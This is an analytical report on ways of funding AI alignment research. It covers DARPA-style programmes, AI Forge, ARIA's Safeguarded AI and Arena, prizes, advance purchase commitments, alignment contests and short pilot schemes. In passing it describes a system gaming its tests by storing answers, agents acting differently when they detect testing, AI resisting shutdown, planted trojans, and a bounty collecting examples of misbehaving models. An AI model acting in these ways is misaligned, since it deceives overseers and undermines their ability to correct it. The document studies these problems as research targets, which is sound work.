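DARPA usually hires programme managers for three to five years. A new manager proposes a technical goal that looks barely possible and, if the agency agrees, funds several teams to try different approaches. The manager sets milestones, checks each team's progress against them, and can move money from a team that falls behind to another team.

DARPA's HACMS programme aimed to make the software in military vehicles very hard to hack. Its teams used formal verification, which means writing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised plan from May 2026, that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. The goal suited a mission programme because teams could test whether they had met it by having hackers try to break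 in.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) attributes the character of the DARPA model to flexible administration and to managers' authority to design a programme, select projects and manage them actively. A DARPA manager can back a proposal that most reviewers disliked and change the plan halfway through. The Alignment Project instead has a panel choose the winners, and each team then delivers what it promised.

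Most of the evidence that the model works comes from past successes such as the early internet, which grew out of a network the agency funded. These successes don't show how many programmes failed, or what the same money would have achieved as ordinary grants.

### Whether alignment fits the model

Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits mission-oriented research on young technologies in an inefficient innovation system. They count a technology as young if it is near the bottom of an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as the technology matures. An innovation system is inefficient when good ideas have trouble reaching the people who could develop or use them.

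Much of alignment research is young enough to meet the first of these conditions. Methods for overseeing systems far more capable than humans remain at an early stage, though methods for making a chatbot follow instructions are more developed, and companies already pay for those. Alignment also meets the condition about inefficiency, because outsiders often can't test their ideas on the best models, and a company that funds a widely useful result captures only part of its value.

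The condition about a mission is harder to meet. Alignment has a clear purpose, but a manager needs to be able to tell whether a team has reached its goal. Nobody can yet set a test like the helicopter's for a system that is much more capable than its testers and might behave well only while they are watching. Narrower goals are more promising, such as building a tool that predicts a certain kind of failure or proving that an oversight scheme works under stated assumptions.

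The model saves money by stopping projects, so the quality of the test matters a lot. Suppose a manager funds four teams at $2 million a year each, and one of them has the right approach. Funding all four for three years costs $24 million. If the manager drops two teams after the first year and one more after the second, at decision points called stage gates, the cost falls to $14 million. If each gate keeps the right team nine times out of ten, that team survives both in 81 per cent of cases, and the manager has $10 million left for other ideas. If the milestones don't help identify the right approach, the remaining team is the right one only a quarter of the time. The manager would then do better to fund all four teams for longer, or to fund theorists through ordinary grants without claiming to measure their progress every year.

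This funding model also relies heavily on the manager. A good manager needs to understand the research well enough to overrule reviewers, and alignment is already short of both researchers and experienced grantmakers.

### Where AI Forge came from

AI Forge began as a one-line recommendation in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, working with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing body.

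In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop to agree on research problems. The participants were staff from eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and people from other parts of government. DARPA and the NSF don't mention any university researchers attending, although universities are meant to do the research.

On 1 June the organisers published the resulting 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas, and promised to revise them every six months:

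- The interpretability challenges cover the causes of a model's behaviour, failures that emerge over long tasks, automated explanation, AI agents, and how to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries.
- The control challenges cover steerability, the origins of a system's components, containment, intervention while a system is running, and tests that predict how it will perform in use.
- The robustness challenges cover corrupted training data, attackers who adapt, groups of AI agents, systems that keep learning after release, and benchmarks.

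AI Forge uses the term "AI control" more broadly than the UK AI Security Institute does in its call. The institute uses it for preventing dangerous actions even when a system attempts them. AI Forge also includes getting a system to pursue the right goals, so its control heading covers much of what this report calls alignment.

Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, said in the NSF and DARPA launch statement that the programme is needed because companies have large models and computing power, universities do deep research, and work that requires both is difficult to pursue in either place. DARPA also tells companies that taking part would give them credibility on national security and help from top academics on problems that don't affect competition between them.

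Letting companies and agencies choose the problems should make it easier to get the results used. It also makes the programme less likely to find neglected ideas, since a problem had to interest a group of companies and officials to be chosen. A DARPA manager working alone could have funded an idea that none of them wanted.

### How AI Forge chooses projects

The organisers first asked universities to describe their expertise, and nearly 130 replied. A university that has joined the forum can then answer a call for proposals, which the nonprofit Riverside Research administers. Selection has four steps:

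1. Each university submits a five-page abstract and a letter of endorsement from its administration.
2. A Governing Council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a pitch day.
3. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a contract with each university.
4. The winners work for 12 months, then demonstrate their results to the council.

These steps should be quicker than writing a full proposal, but some other rules exclude many people. Each university may submit only one abstract, on one challenge. If it sends several, Riverside forwards only the first that meets the formal requirements, according to GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's site. If the country's 20 best teams worked at eight universities, at most eight of them could lead a bid, and university administrators, who may know little about alignment, would choose which ones. The others could join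 bids led elsewhere. The rule spreads opportunities widely and limits how much the council has to read, but the Alignment Project's 800 applications from 466 institutions suggest that it could exclude many ideas.

Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. A professor at an American university on a work visa could direct the technical work, but someone else would have to be the official lead. All foreign participants, including permanent residents, must submit identity documents and a justification for their involvement, and get approval before the pitch phase. An agency worried about espionage has reasons for these rules, but they are a real drawback in a field as small and international as alignment.

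National laboratories can't take part, even as junior partners, so teams can't use the Department of Energy's supercomputers or cleared staff. AI Forge plans to provide computing and access to frontier models through the cloud instead. Teams list their computing and access needs separately from their budget, which in the first cycle could not exceed $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Marge had earlier invited universities to think of projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more.

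Model access could be worth more to some teams than the money, since few university grants include a way to study the newest systems. GovSignals' guidance doesn't specify which models teams will get or whether they will have access to the models' internals, which matters most to interpretability researchers.

A year is enough time for existing staff to run an experiment, but it is very short for a group that has to recruit, and shorter than a doctorate. The lead researcher must spend at least 20 per cent of their time on the project, so a professor can keep teaching and running other work. The organisers expect to issue a call about every six months, so unsuccessful teams can revise their ideas for a later one.

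AI Forge therefore shares DARPA's speed and fixed goals, but a council makes the choices that a manager would normally make. Teams may also face little rivalry. If the whole $40 million went to projects at the first-cycle cap, it would fund 26 of them, an average of fewer than two for each of the 15 challenges, which is too few for a manager to compare approaches to the same problem.

### AI Forge's progress

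By August 2026 applications for the first cycle had closed, and GovSignals had promised a schedule for the next. The organisers had also rewritten the agenda. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* now lists nine challenges under four headings. The fourth heading, "AI assurance", covers when people can justifiably trust a system or its results. The list also includes control of AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. By the same calculation, this shorter list would allow almost three projects per challenge.

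On 25 November, the AI Forge site still advertised a schedule due on 23 October and showed no awards. Riverside may be negotiating unannounced contracts, but sixteen months after the Action Plan, AI Forge had no publicly named research project. Measured from its June launch, it was not yet slower than the Alignment Project, which took almost seven months to announce its winners.

One of the three partners, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is also in trouble. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and now has to report informally to the White House. It has the most direct experience of the three in testing frontier models, and its weakness leaves more of the programme to DARPA and the NSF.

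### Safeguarded AI's original plan

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's fund. David Dalrymple, its first programme director, started it in 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular use, such as balancing an electricity grid.

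Engineers would describe the grid and the outcomes they wanted to avoid, and the system would need a mathematical proof that the risk of those outcomes was acceptably low. The proof would be reliable only if the description was accurate, and it would not cover hazards the engineers forgot. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers of this kind.

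ARIA divided the work into three parts, and later changed all of them.

| Part | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A common mathematical language, software and ways for people to check the results | Continues with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant to a nonprofit that would train AI systems to use the tools | Cancelled in 2025 before ARIA chose a winner |
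| Applications | Demonstrations in areas such as power grids, clinical trials and telecommunications | First-phase projects continue; ARIA dropped the second phase in favour of cybersecurity |

### Why ARIA changed course

The machine learning part had two phases. In the first, ARIA offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. In the second, ARIA (2025) invited anyone to compete for the £18 million, with a deadline of 1 October.

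As the deadline approached, Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would win. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and companies seemed likely to produce most of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple told two colleagues this, and one of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" On a call soon afterwards, the chief executive agreed, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

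Every ARIA programme is supposed to pursue something that is unlikely to happen without the agency. *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's original plan for the programme, states this additionality condition on its first page. Once Dalrymple expected companies to do the work, spending the £18 million on it no longer met the condition, so ARIA moved the money to the tools.

Later evidence supports the general trend Dalrymple forecast. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software without help, a job that would take human engineers two to 17 weeks. However, writing software is easier than proving it correct.

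Stopping was cheap for ARIA, which had spent only the first-phase money, but less so for anyone who had prepared a bid at their own expense. A funder that wants to be able to cancel at the last minute could pay every serious applicant a modest fee, since good teams may otherwise hesitate to apply next time.

The applications part lost its second phase for a different reason. Dalrymple's plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would offer a safe way to use it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* concedes that events have "falsified", or nearly falsified, this assumption. Ammann also thinks countries have become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA now wants to use the tools to make software and infrastructure harder to attack.

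Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, is now director. Such handovers are normal under the DARPA model. It helped that Ammann already knew the teams, because the programme is due to end in late 2027.

### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and York. By September 2026, it had marked at least seven theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's project on a mathematical theory of safe learning, which is closer to alignment than most of the others. "Closed" may only mean that a grant reached its planned end.

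ARIA highlights an applied project on medicine supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chains, and identified the most promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. This is sensible preparation, but it doesn't yet show that an AI system can run a supply chain with a guarantee of safety.

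The cybersecurity work has a much clearer test. ARIA is inviting teams to work in eight-week cycles to build important pieces of software with computer-checked proofs of security, and a separate team will try to break what they build. This closely resembles HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. The agency accepts applications at any time, reviews them every quarter, and may fund nobody in a given round. It has not yet named the winners of an earlier call that closed in July.

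It is debatable how much of this is alignment research. Secure software would limit the damage a misaligned AI system could do, but wouldn't make the system pursue what people intend. Ammann lists several open questions for the programme, including whether alignment methods will keep working as AI advances. The answer partly determines how far the programme can rely on AI, so the programme, which began as a route to safe AI, now needs other people's alignment research to succeed.

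The tools might also help more directly. In the example at the start of this report, a system earned full marks by storing the answers to its tests. Dalrymple argues that a proof is harder to cheat because it has to cover every possible input, not just the tested ones. ARIA plans to give the tools away, so frontier companies could use them in training. The companies would probably get more capable models as well as less cheating in their code, and ARIA has no say in how they use those models.

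### Does a security mission pick the wrong problems?

AI Forge exists to serve national security. Critics of funding alignment this way could argue that its sponsors will fund whatever makes AI useful to the military and intelligence agencies, and neglect the hardest alignment problems. Eleven of the 13 government sponsors listed on the forum's site are defence or intelligence bodies, and the other two are the NSF and the renamed testing centre.

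The wording of the challenges partly supports this objection. Several are requests for safeguards that don't reduce a system's performance on its mission. A researcher might find that the safest design is slower or refuses more tasks, and a sponsor who has ruled out any loss of performance may not want to hear it. The challenge on systems that keep learning after release goes further, starting from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and aiming to make such systems secure. An alignment researcher might reasonably ask first whether anyone should deploy them, since their behaviour may drift from what the developers tested.

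The June report repeatedly describes a system's task as following its operator's intent. A model that does this perfectly is aligned with its operator, but this leaves open whether other people could correct it and whether it should refuse an unlawful order. A military sponsor may prefer to settle those questions outside the research programme.

The reply is that research on reliability carries over from military to civilian AI. The same report discusses systems whose training objective fails to capture what people wanted, systems whose learned goals diverge from their operators', and agents that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. These are central problems in alignment, and an army has as much reason to fear them as a hospital does. Another challenge is to work out how people can judge scientific work by AI systems that know more than they do, which is almost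 exactly what oversight researchers have been asking. The projects count as fundamental research and should normally be published under open licences, so civilians could use the results.

HACMS gives this reply some support. The military paid for it, and a decade later Dalrymple suggested using its approach to protect the internet connections of civilian systems such as power grids and water supplies, though ARIA has yet to show that this works. But nearly every user wants the same kind of resistance to hacking. The reply is strong for tools that detect hidden failures, which are similarly general, and weaker for work on what an AI system should do when its operator and the public disagree.

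Safeguarded AI also complicates the objection, because it moved towards cybersecurity within about two years without any military direction. ARIA is a civilian agency, and Dalrymple designed the programme around the risks of advanced AI. But ARIA wanted results sooner, and security offered fast feedback and a clear test. An alignment programme with no military sponsor would face the same pressure, so ending military involvement in AI Forge would solve only part of the problem.

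The $40 million would also probably not go to purer alignment research otherwise, because Congress and the Pentagon have many other uses for it. The demand on researchers' time matters more, since a professor who spends a year on a military challenge may put off something more fundamental. That loss is small if AI Forge mainly attracts security and machine learning experts who are new to alignment, and larger if it draws on the few hundred people already in the field.

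Good research may not even change how the sponsor behaves. A tool that reveals a dangerous flaw won't help much if nobody has the time or authority to act on it. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. The department's current strategy puts speed first, and officials reported 378 uses of AI as of February. The auditors found that the office responsible for trustworthy AI had problems with staffing and coordination across the department.

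The NSF is best placed to widen the programme. It could reserve part of the budget for alignment research that no defence agency has asked for, and have alignment researchers from outside government choose those projects. Theoretical work that takes more than 12 months to produce results would still need another funder.

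## Prizes and advance purchase commitments

A funder that can't predict who will solve a problem, or how long it will take, can promise to pay for the solution. How much the researchers risk under this kind of pull funding depends on its form:

- A prize goes to the first or best entry that meets published rules. A team that fails, or comes second, loses everything it spent.
- A bounty is a set payment for every item that qualifies, such as each security flaw that someone finds in a program. Contributors usually risk only a few hours or days per attempt.
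- An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a certain amount of a product at a certain price if someone develops it. The supplier may have to pay for a factory as well as the research, and can still lose money if customers don't want the product.

### How large the reward has to be

A team that cares only about its average return needs a reward of at least its cost divided by its chance of success. A $5 million effort with a 10 per cent chance therefore needs at least $50 million. Delay raises that minimum to about $80 million if the team spends the money at the start, waits five years for the reward and could have earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere. A risk-averse team will want more.

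Competition also raises the reward needed. If five such teams work independently, and draw lots when more than one succeeds, the chance that somebody wins is 41 per cent, but each team has only about an 8 per cent chance of collecting. For teams to break even, the reward has to be about $61 million, even without delay. The funder pays it 41 per cent of the time, so its average cost is $25 million, the same as the five teams' total spending.

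A prize doesn't make research cheaper on average. Its main advantage is that the funder doesn't have to judge each team's chances. If a project costs $5 million and the researchers privately put their chances at 2 per cent, they would need a $250 million prize to break even. They will ignore a $50 million prize, but they might well apply for a grant. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, make a similar case for vaccines, though they want rewards to supplement grants rather than replace them. One reason to keep grants is that a good team without $5 million can't enter unless an investor backs it.

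### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-documented purchase commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that it killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had little reason to build factories for these countries, because buyers could force the price down once the factories existed. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models a purchase commitment as a way to solve this problem, which economists call hold-up.

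Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. From 2009 Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, offered ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Each company also received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to how much it promised to supply, paid as an extra amount on its early doses. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the projected need, which entitled each to $225 million. Linking the money to capacity was important because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

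By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues report that it had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But the estimate is of the vaccine's effect, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder's best evidence for the pneumococcal vaccine commitment is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the slower rate, 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. One comparison isn't conclusive, and reviewers for The Unjournal saw obvious further checks to run on the estimates. All three researchers also helped design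 the commitment.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is much more critical. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so poor countries lacked it because of its price, not a lack of research. Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the money, yet shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. The final evaluation published by Gavi found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on vaccines already in development, but it did find that supply grew and that coverage was probably higher than it would otherwise have been.

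Critics also thought $3.50 was too much. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little would have been a worse mistake. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse $2. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50.

There is fairly good evidence that the vaccine commitment got vaccines to children sooner, but poor evidence that it caused anyone to invent one. Alignment mostly needs invention. Its results are usually papers or software, which cost almost nothing to copy, so a funder doesn't need to persuade companies to build factories. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025), which also covers the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, argues that purchase commitments show strong promise but need other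 measures alongside them.

No funder appears to have made a purchase commitment for alignment. Under vaccine purchase commitments, countries paid part of the price themselves. Requiring buyers to do the same for an untried product would test whether anyone wanted it. For example, a funder could promise to top up what frontier companies pay for a tool that detects hidden faults in models. The companies' payments would show that they found the tool useful, though they might value it mainly for improving their products.

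### What alignment contests have paid for

Alignment contests have been tiny by comparison. In an early one, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano received over 40 entries in two months and split $15,000 among six winners (*Announcement*).

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's theory group, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief steals it but makes the camera show it still in place. A system that has learned to give the answers people expect might say the diamond is safe, even if it has information about the theft.

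The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had found a counterexample to every training strategy it could think of. Under the rules in its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned $5,000 if ARC needed a counterexample it hadn't already published to defeat it. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. Eight of the 25 entrants in the first round won prizes, sharing $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

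The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and awarded $274,000, but nobody won $50,000. *ELK prize results* reports that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC published the main families of proposals with counterexamples to each, so that others could avoid repeating them. It admitted to making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. ARC also wanted to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute, which is a reasonable argument for paying for ideas it had already considered.

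AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems: how to stop AI systems from learning goals that their developers didn't intend, and how to design a system that lets people shut it down. Open Philanthropy supported the shutdown contest with a $75,000 grant. The organisers received 118 entries and awarded $66,000 in total, with seven main prizes and five others of $1,000 each.

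Two of the winners proved theorems. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for showing roughly that, under certain assumptions, a more useful AI agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. Maximilian Snyder proved that no agent can consistently satisfy two conditions that a designer might want. Both results are negative, but they show that a successful design has to break at least one of the assumptions. Thornley also sketched a possible solution and planned to keep working on it. Neither ARC nor AI Alignment Awards reported that a company had used a winning idea.

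Another $6,000 went to a team that had used language models to write 154 sets of tests for other models. A prize that small is very unlikely to have caused that much work, so its additionality was probably close to zero.

Bounties can collect examples of AI systems misbehaving. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran one for five weeks in 2025. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions, nine of which won between $250 and $1,000. The organisers ran each scenario in an isolated environment to confirm the behaviour. But contributors could keep rewriting a scenario until a model misbehaved, and one judging criterion was "viral potential". So although the collection is good evidence that models can behave in these ways, it is weak evidence of how often they do.

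| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Average per entry | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Over 40 | $15,000 | Under $375 | Mowshowitz and colleagues |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | $274,000 | About $1,390 | Alignment Research Center |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $66,000 | About $560 | AI Alignment Awards |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | $3,750 | About $13 | Turtayev and colleagues |

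If a day's work costs $500, ARC paid for less than three days per entry and AI Alignment Awards paid for about one. Sums this small can attract newcomers and reward a clever idea, but researchers could not plan a year of work around them.

### Automatic scores and hidden answers

ARC's 2026 contest relies less on fuzzy judgements because a computer scores every entry. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites people to improve on ARC's methods for estimating how a neural network behaves. Entrants receive a network's weights and predict the average activity of its artificial neurons. They aim to use the weights to predict this more accurately than they could by running the network on many sample inputs and averaging the results, with the same amount of computing. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total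 prize money at more than $150,000.

The scoring is objective, but it can still reward the wrong work. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* says each team could submit 50 entries a day, which gave teams many chances to adjust their methods to the scoring. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that most improves understanding, and its own researchers choose the winners. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* discourage finely tuned constants and opaque code that AI has optimised. The contest also uses networks with random weights, because trained networks, the ones that matter for safety, are much harder to work with.

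Organisers can also make a prize harder to game by hiding the answers. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a $4,000 contest to rediscover "trojans", faults deliberately planted in a model so that there is a known right answer. Schmidt Sciences has designed a competition in which one set of teams uses interpretability tools to detect deceptive behaviour in models without knowing what to look for. Martian, an AI company, focused its $1 million interpretability prize on models that write code, partly because code is testable.

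### ARIA's Arena

The largest planned competition is part of Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million at ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI. The programme concerns AI agents that deal with one another on people's behalf. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the competition will take place in an "Arena", a physical space in Britain where agents run small businesses, make payments and operate machines. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in those organisations.

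In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), ARIA planned to award £250,000 a quarter, plus a £1 million grand prize each "season". If a season lasts a year, that comes to £2 million a year. ARIA also expected to spend about £10 million over three years, or £3.3 million a year, on building and running the Arena. A credible test can evidently cost more than the prizes. It can also take longer than expected. ARIA had planned to launch in October 2026 but now expects to launch in early 2027.

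ARIA proposed scoring agents on both usefulness and security, since an agent could protect its secrets simply by refusing to communicate. It also asked for defences against teams that enter under many false identities, steal rivals' strategies or break out of the test environment. These precautions make cheating harder, but the competition still tests security more than alignment, because developers could train an agent to follow the Arena's rules without making it behave well elsewhere.

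ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) also advertised push funding, with grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tools and basic research. Such grants reduce the prize a team needs. If a grant covers half of a $5 million effort with a 10 per cent chance of success, the minimum prize falls from $50 million to $25 million.

### A theorem and a forecast

Pull funding looks very attractive if the target is a theorem, such as a proof that an oversight scheme works under stated assumptions. The funder writes the theorem's statement in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies every logical step of each entry, then accepts or rejects it. Nobody needs to trust the winner or read hundreds of failed attempts, many of which AI systems may have written.

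The funder still has to choose the right statement. If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a worthless proof. The funder could publish a draft of the statement first and pay a small bounty to anyone who finds a contradiction or a trivial proof. It should also pay for a disproof. A team that spends $5 million for a 10 per cent chance of proving the statement and another 10 per cent chance of disproving it needs a $25 million reward to break even on average, compared with $50 million if the funder pays only for a proof.

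Even then, a prize for a stated theorem would miss much of what theorists contribute, which is deciding what to prove. Thornley and Snyder chose their own statements, and a funder that already knew which ones to specify would have needed them less. A contest with expert judges can reward such work, though its decisions would be more subjective. Neither kind of contest can establish that a theorem's assumptions hold for real AI systems.

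Suppose a funder offers $50 million for a training method that will keep much more capable models honest. No present test can confirm that a method will do this, so the judges would have to rely on how it performs on today's models. If 200 teams enter and two have methods that would work on the more capable models, a test that both of these pass, along with 5 per cent of the rest, would leave about 12 passing entries, of which only one in six would work. If the large prize encourages teams to work on passing the test, and the share of bad entries that pass rises to 20 per cent, only about one in 21 would work. Grantmakers rely on weak evidence too, but a team with a grant gets paid even if it reports that its method failed.

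The funder could instead wait for the more capable models. The delay would make the reward more expensive, and a company would have to lend its models to the judges. A compromise is to collect the methods now and test them on models released a year later, so that teams can't tune their methods to those models. This would be worth a modest prize because it would show whether a method still works after one generation of progress, though it would provide little evidence about systems far beyond that.

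Bounties for alignment research are much safer if they reward people for showing that a method fails. Anyone who claims to have broken a method can demonstrate the failure, and the judges can repeat the demonstration, as Palisade's judges did. A funder could give several teams ordinary grants to develop methods and offer outsiders $100,000 for each serious flaw they find. Even if nobody finds one, the methods may still fail on stronger models, so the funder shouldn't award their developers a prize for that result.

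## Testing many ideas in short cycles

A funder who can't tell which ideas are good can pay for a cheap test of each one. AE Studio's case for backing 100 unlikely ideas depends on the tests being cheap, because 100 full projects at $1 million each would cost almost three times as much as the whole Alignment Project.

### Pilots, stage gates and follow-on money

A pilot is a small study to find out whether an idea deserves a full project. Suppose a researcher thinks that changing the order of a model's training examples would make the model more honest. In a pilot, an engineer could train one copy of a small open model in the usual order and another in the new order, then give both the same honesty test. The funder then reviews the results at a stage gate and either stops the work, pays for another small test or approves a full project.

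If a funder hasn't set aside follow-on money for those full projects, a successful researcher will have to spend months applying elsewhere, and the engineers who know the experiment will probably have moved on by then.

It helps to agree on a pass mark before the pilot starts, since people can find something encouraging in almost any result afterwards. But a rigid pass mark can mislead. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models propose 415 small experiments that followed up recent papers on language models, each with a pass mark fixed in advance. Four tested the same idea. Three passed with a mark of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed with a mark of 8. Yet all three AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea. A funder could treat the pass mark as the default and let a reviewer overrule it with written reasons.

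### When pilots are worth the money

Suppose a funder has $10 million and 100 ideas. Five of the ideas are useful, but nobody knows which. A full project costs $1 million and always shows whether an idea is useful. If the funder picks ten ideas at random and runs a full project on each, it will find 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 useful ideas on average.

The funder could instead spend $4 million on a $40,000 pilot for every idea and keep $6 million for six full projects. If 70 per cent of the useful ideas and 10 per cent of the useless ones pass the pilots, an average of 3.5 useful and 9.5 useless ideas will remain. Six projects drawn from those 13 will include an average of 6 × 3.5/13, or about 1.6 useful ideas. That is about three times as many as the same $10 million would fund without pilots.

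If half the useless ideas pass, the 3.5 useful ones are mixed with 47.5 useless ones. Six projects chosen from them would include only about 0.4 useful ideas on average, fewer than if the funder had skipped the pilots. The two approaches do equally well when about 41 per cent of useless ideas pass.

| How the funder spends $10M | Useful ideas that pass | Useless ideas that pass | Full projects | Useful ideas found |
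|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilots | | | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 pilots at $40,000; 10% of useless ideas pass | 3.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 100 pilots at $40,000; 50% of useless ideas pass | 3.5 | 47.5 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 100 pilots at $40,000; 5% of useless ideas pass | 3.5 | 4.75 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 100 pilots at $20,000; 10% of useless ideas pass | 3.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 2.2 |

In this example, halving the share of useless ideas that pass does more good than halving the price of a pilot. So a funder with extra money should probably spend it on better tests, for example by repeating each experiment several times.

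Running too many pilots can also be a mistake. If the funder runs 100, seven of the 13 ideas that pass get no follow-on money. If it ran only 50, about 6.5 would pass, and the remaining $8 million would usually cover them all. The funder would find about as many useful ideas and have nearly $2 million left over.

Nobody appears to have measured these pass rates for alignment research, but there is some evidence that experts have trouble choosing from proposals alone. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only strong preferences. This makes cheap experiments more attractive, but people who disagree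 about a proposal may also disagree about the results of an ambiguous pilot.

Even well-run pilots are a poor way to judge some ideas. A theorist may need a year to find the right definition and have nothing to show after two weeks. A funder who required every idea to pass a short experiment would reject most theory, so theorists need another way to get funded, such as ordinary grants.

### AICRAFT

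AICRAFT, the DARPA-funded scheme run by AE Studio, applies this approach on a small scale. AE Studio's premise is that alignment researchers have more ideas than they can test, while the United States has many more machine learning engineers than alignment researchers. Someone with ten ideas might have time for two or three, so AE Studio lends them a team of engineers and a manager. The process has five steps:

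1. A researcher submits a 500-word abstract on an idea in alignment, AI control or interpretability that two weeks of work could test. Applications closed on 27 March 2026, and AE Studio promised decisions by late April.
2. AE Studio's staff call the promising applicants and choose six.
3. The engineers build and run the experiment over two weeks, putting in at least 60 hours. The researcher spends about two hours a week on planning and reviewing the work, and gets $1,000. AE Studio supplies cloud computing and access to frontier models through the companies' commercial services.
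4. The researcher receives a final report with documented results.
5. AE Studio recommends promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension, provided the researcher is available.

This arrangement avoids hiring, one of the slowest parts of an ordinary grant. It also lets people with full-time jobs test an idea their employer won't support. But 60 hours is less than two weeks of full-time work for one engineer, so it suits a single experiment on an existing model much better than a large training run.

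Six pilots are also too few to show whether the method finds good ideas. If AE Studio's choices were no better than the ideas in the example above, and its pilots passed 70 per cent of useful ideas and 10 per cent of useless ones, the chance of at least one useful idea passing would be about 19 per cent, and the chance of at least one useless idea passing would be about 45 per cent. AE Studio's choices may well be better than that, but DARPA would still learn more about whether researchers and hired engineers work well together than about the quality of the ideas.

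No results from the six pilots appear to be public, and neither AE Studio nor DARPA seems to have named a pilot that won an extension. AE Studio had hoped that success would lead to much larger government spending on alignment.

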